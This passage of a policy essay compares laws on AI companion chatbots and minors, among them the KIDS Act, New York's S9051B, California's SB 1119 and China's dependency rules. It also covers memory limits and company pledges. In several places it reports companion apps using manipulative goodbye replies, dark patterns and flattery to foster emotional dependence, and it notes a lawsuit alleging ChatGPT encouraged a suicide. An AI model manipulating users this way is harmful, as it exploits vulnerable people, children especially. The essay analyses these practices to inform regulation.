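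The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out that if a child confides in a chatbot and it says it is proud of her, the law might treat this either as harmless support or as banned flattery. It also notes that the law applies to outputs "at any point" in an interaction, so a company might be liable for one stray sentence. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says companies may restrict tutoring and homework tools as a result.

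Language models are unpredictable enough that a stray harmful sentence is a serious worry. California's newer law, SB 1119, handles this better because it generally requires reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits, so a company can show that it tried to prevent harm. A child may still hear a harmful sentence despite these measures.

China's rules apply to adults too. 杨 (2026) says in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, an article from the state magazine Beijing Review, that they cover services offering "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude work, education and customer service. Companies must warn users who show signs of excessive dependence, and remind anyone who has been chatting for more than two hours how long they have been chatting. When a user asks to stop, the service must stop at once and may not keep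 the user talking. This last rule is the most direct legal answer to the goodbye tactics De Freitas and his colleagues found, because a regulator doesn't have to prove harm or deception.

### Telling attachment from dependence in advance

The KIDS Act relies on companies being able to predict, before a product goes on sale, whether children will become dependent on it. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her, and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, but over several months she may come to rely on it more than on people. The same messages could affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old quite differently.

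A short test before launch would probably not show whether teenagers would become dependent on a product over time. Chandra and colleagues found that adults became more attached but not more dependent over five weeks. A company might find the same in teenagers and still learn very little about what would happen in a year. It also couldn't ethically keep the test running until some of the children became dependent.

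New York bans features whether or not they cause dependence, which makes its law easier to apply but forces companies to remove harmless features along with harmful ones. China's warnings have the opposite weakness, because a company doesn't have to act until a user shows signs of dependence. Those signs can be ambiguous. 杨 describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it about the weather, her medicines and her yellowing houseplant, and feels more at ease with it around. She may be attached to it, but nothing in the account suggests that it harms her.

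Time spent is also an imperfect sign. Among French teenagers who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. Galissaire warns against reading this as addiction, but the question does at least measure whether teenagers themselves object to the time they spend, which a two-hour timer cannot do.

Lawmakers should treat features differently according to what children would lose without them. They can ban simulated hurt in advance, because few children benefit from it. Friendliness and encouragement are more useful, so it makes more sense to allow them and watch for harm. The KIDS Act would require companies to monitor their products after launch, but it exempts micro and small enterprises. Under EU law, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff, yet a company with 40 staff could run a companion app with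 a million users. It would be better to base the exemption on how many children use the product.

Roeingh notices another gap. Article 14 does not expressly mention training, even though training alone can make a chatbot warmer. But it does cover "system behaviours", so a company would still be responsible for what the trained model does.

### The dispute over memory

The KIDS Act would also stop chatbots, by default, from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations. As Roeingh describes it, recital 32 gives two reasons: memory lets a company accumulate sensitive information about a child, and it can reinforce harmful patterns over time. The rule has an exception for information that is necessary for safety, so if a boy mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, the chatbot could take that into account the next day.

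New York's limit covers less information but has no such exception. A chatbot may not use anything about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters that it learned more than 12 hours ago or in a previous session. It could therefore use the fact that a student had finished the chapter on fractions, but perhaps not that she is dyslexic. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. The law may prevent the chatbot from warning the child.

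That is a bad result, and New York could fix it with a safety exception. But a company would have to store and analyse yesterday's conversation to know whether it matters for safety, so it would still accumulate the sensitive information that worried the Commission. The company could reduce this problem by keeping only a short list of facts, such as allergies and recent talk of self-harm, and deleting the rest.

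Memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But the trial followed only adults for a month, so it doesn't settle whether to drop the limits for children. Most adults know that software can remember a person without caring about them, but a 10-year-old may find that harder to believe of a companion that remembers her hamster's funeral. She might also use the same companion for years, and the trial can't show how such a long record would affect her.

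Privacy would still be a reason to limit a chatbot's memory even if memory had no effect on attachment at any age. It is a good reason to give children and parents control over what the chatbot remembers, but a weaker reason for a total ban on memory, and a ban would also make the chatbot a worse tutor.

### What companies say they do

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its goal was not to hold people's attention. That October, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The company distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The KIDS Act needs a similar line between attachment and dependence. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, which was more than a million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

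Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should not try to maximise engagement or reliance. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and says Claude can give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of it. The principle is sound, but it has the difficulty Ruth's case raised, because the bond itself can affect what a person endorses.

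Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. De Freitas and his colleagues audited only companion apps, so their results don't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic keep their promises.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, and it began checking ages with selfies in early 2026. Replika's terms restrict the app to adults. Such rules work only if companies enforce them. In the June 2026 French survey, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they regularly used AI companions, although most of these services officially exclude children under 13. That figure covers AI companions in general, so it doesn't show whether Character.AI's checks were failing.

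Age limits also leave the design for adults unchanged. Replika and Character.AI were among the apps that gave manipulative replies in the goodbye audit. *AI Companions* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, examined five of the most popular companion apps. It counted 276 dark patterns, which are design tricks that steer people against their own interests, and 171 instances of the software presenting itself as human-like. The totals don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter them, but they suggest the practices are common among companion apps.

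### Allegations, settlements and findings

Regulators and courts have so far established much less than one might expect from the number of cases. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists several actions that differ considerably in legal status.

- **Allegations.** In January 2025, three organisations complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that Replika's maker, Luka, used faked testimonials and manipulative sales tactics. Texas opened an investigation into Character.AI in March 2026 over alleged mental health services aimed at children. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI and allege that ChatGPT encouraged him.
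- **Settlements.** In January 2026, families settled five wrongful-death lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots. Mills treats these as establishing liability, but a settlement ends a case without a court deciding who was at fault.
- **Findings.** In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that Replika's age checks were inadequate, that Luka lacked a sufficient legal basis for processing emotional data, and that it had not been open enough about how it used the data.

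The Italian decision confirms that Replika's policy and practice differed on age. It does not establish that making users attached was itself unlawful.

### Gaps for adults and for people already attached

Lawmakers have good reason to start with children. A European Parliament (2025) resolution describes minors as more vulnerable to AI companions because their cognitive abilities are still developing. But the Virginia report also found documented emotional harm among adults, who have received much less protection.

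Europe's ban on manipulation protects adults only against serious harm, while China gives adults a specific right to leave a conversation with a chatbot. Other countries could copy the Chinese provision without restricting anyone's freedom much, since hardly any adult wants a chatbot that makes it hard to leave.

Consent gets less attention. The twelve state laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to software, but not why the software claims to miss them or how a month of such claims tends to affect them. The laws also don't require a waiting period before Milo becomes Ruth's boyfriend. Under New York's new law, S9051B, a company must give users the child's version until it has checked their age, and it can't take their word for it. The law doesn't protect adults who pass the check, and those who refuse it lose the romance, the flattery and the remembered confidences.

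Exploitation is the least regulated of the three. Neither SB 243's listed duties nor S9051B would stop a company from raising the price for people who have become attached, or from withdrawing their companion without notice. The European Policy Centre wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support, and to impose a duty of care in emotionally sensitive settings. The advertising limit is more precise than the duty of care, and would remove one incentive to keep someone like Leo talking.

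New rules can also hurt people who are already attached to a chatbot, as they hurt Li Linlin in China. New York's law, S9051B, takes effect about nine weeks after the governor signed it. If companies do nothing until then, a teenager who has confided in a chatbot all year could find on New Year's Day that it no longer remembers her troubles or behaves like a friend. Companies could use the nine weeks to explain the change to young users and help them find someone else to talk to, but the law doesn't require this.
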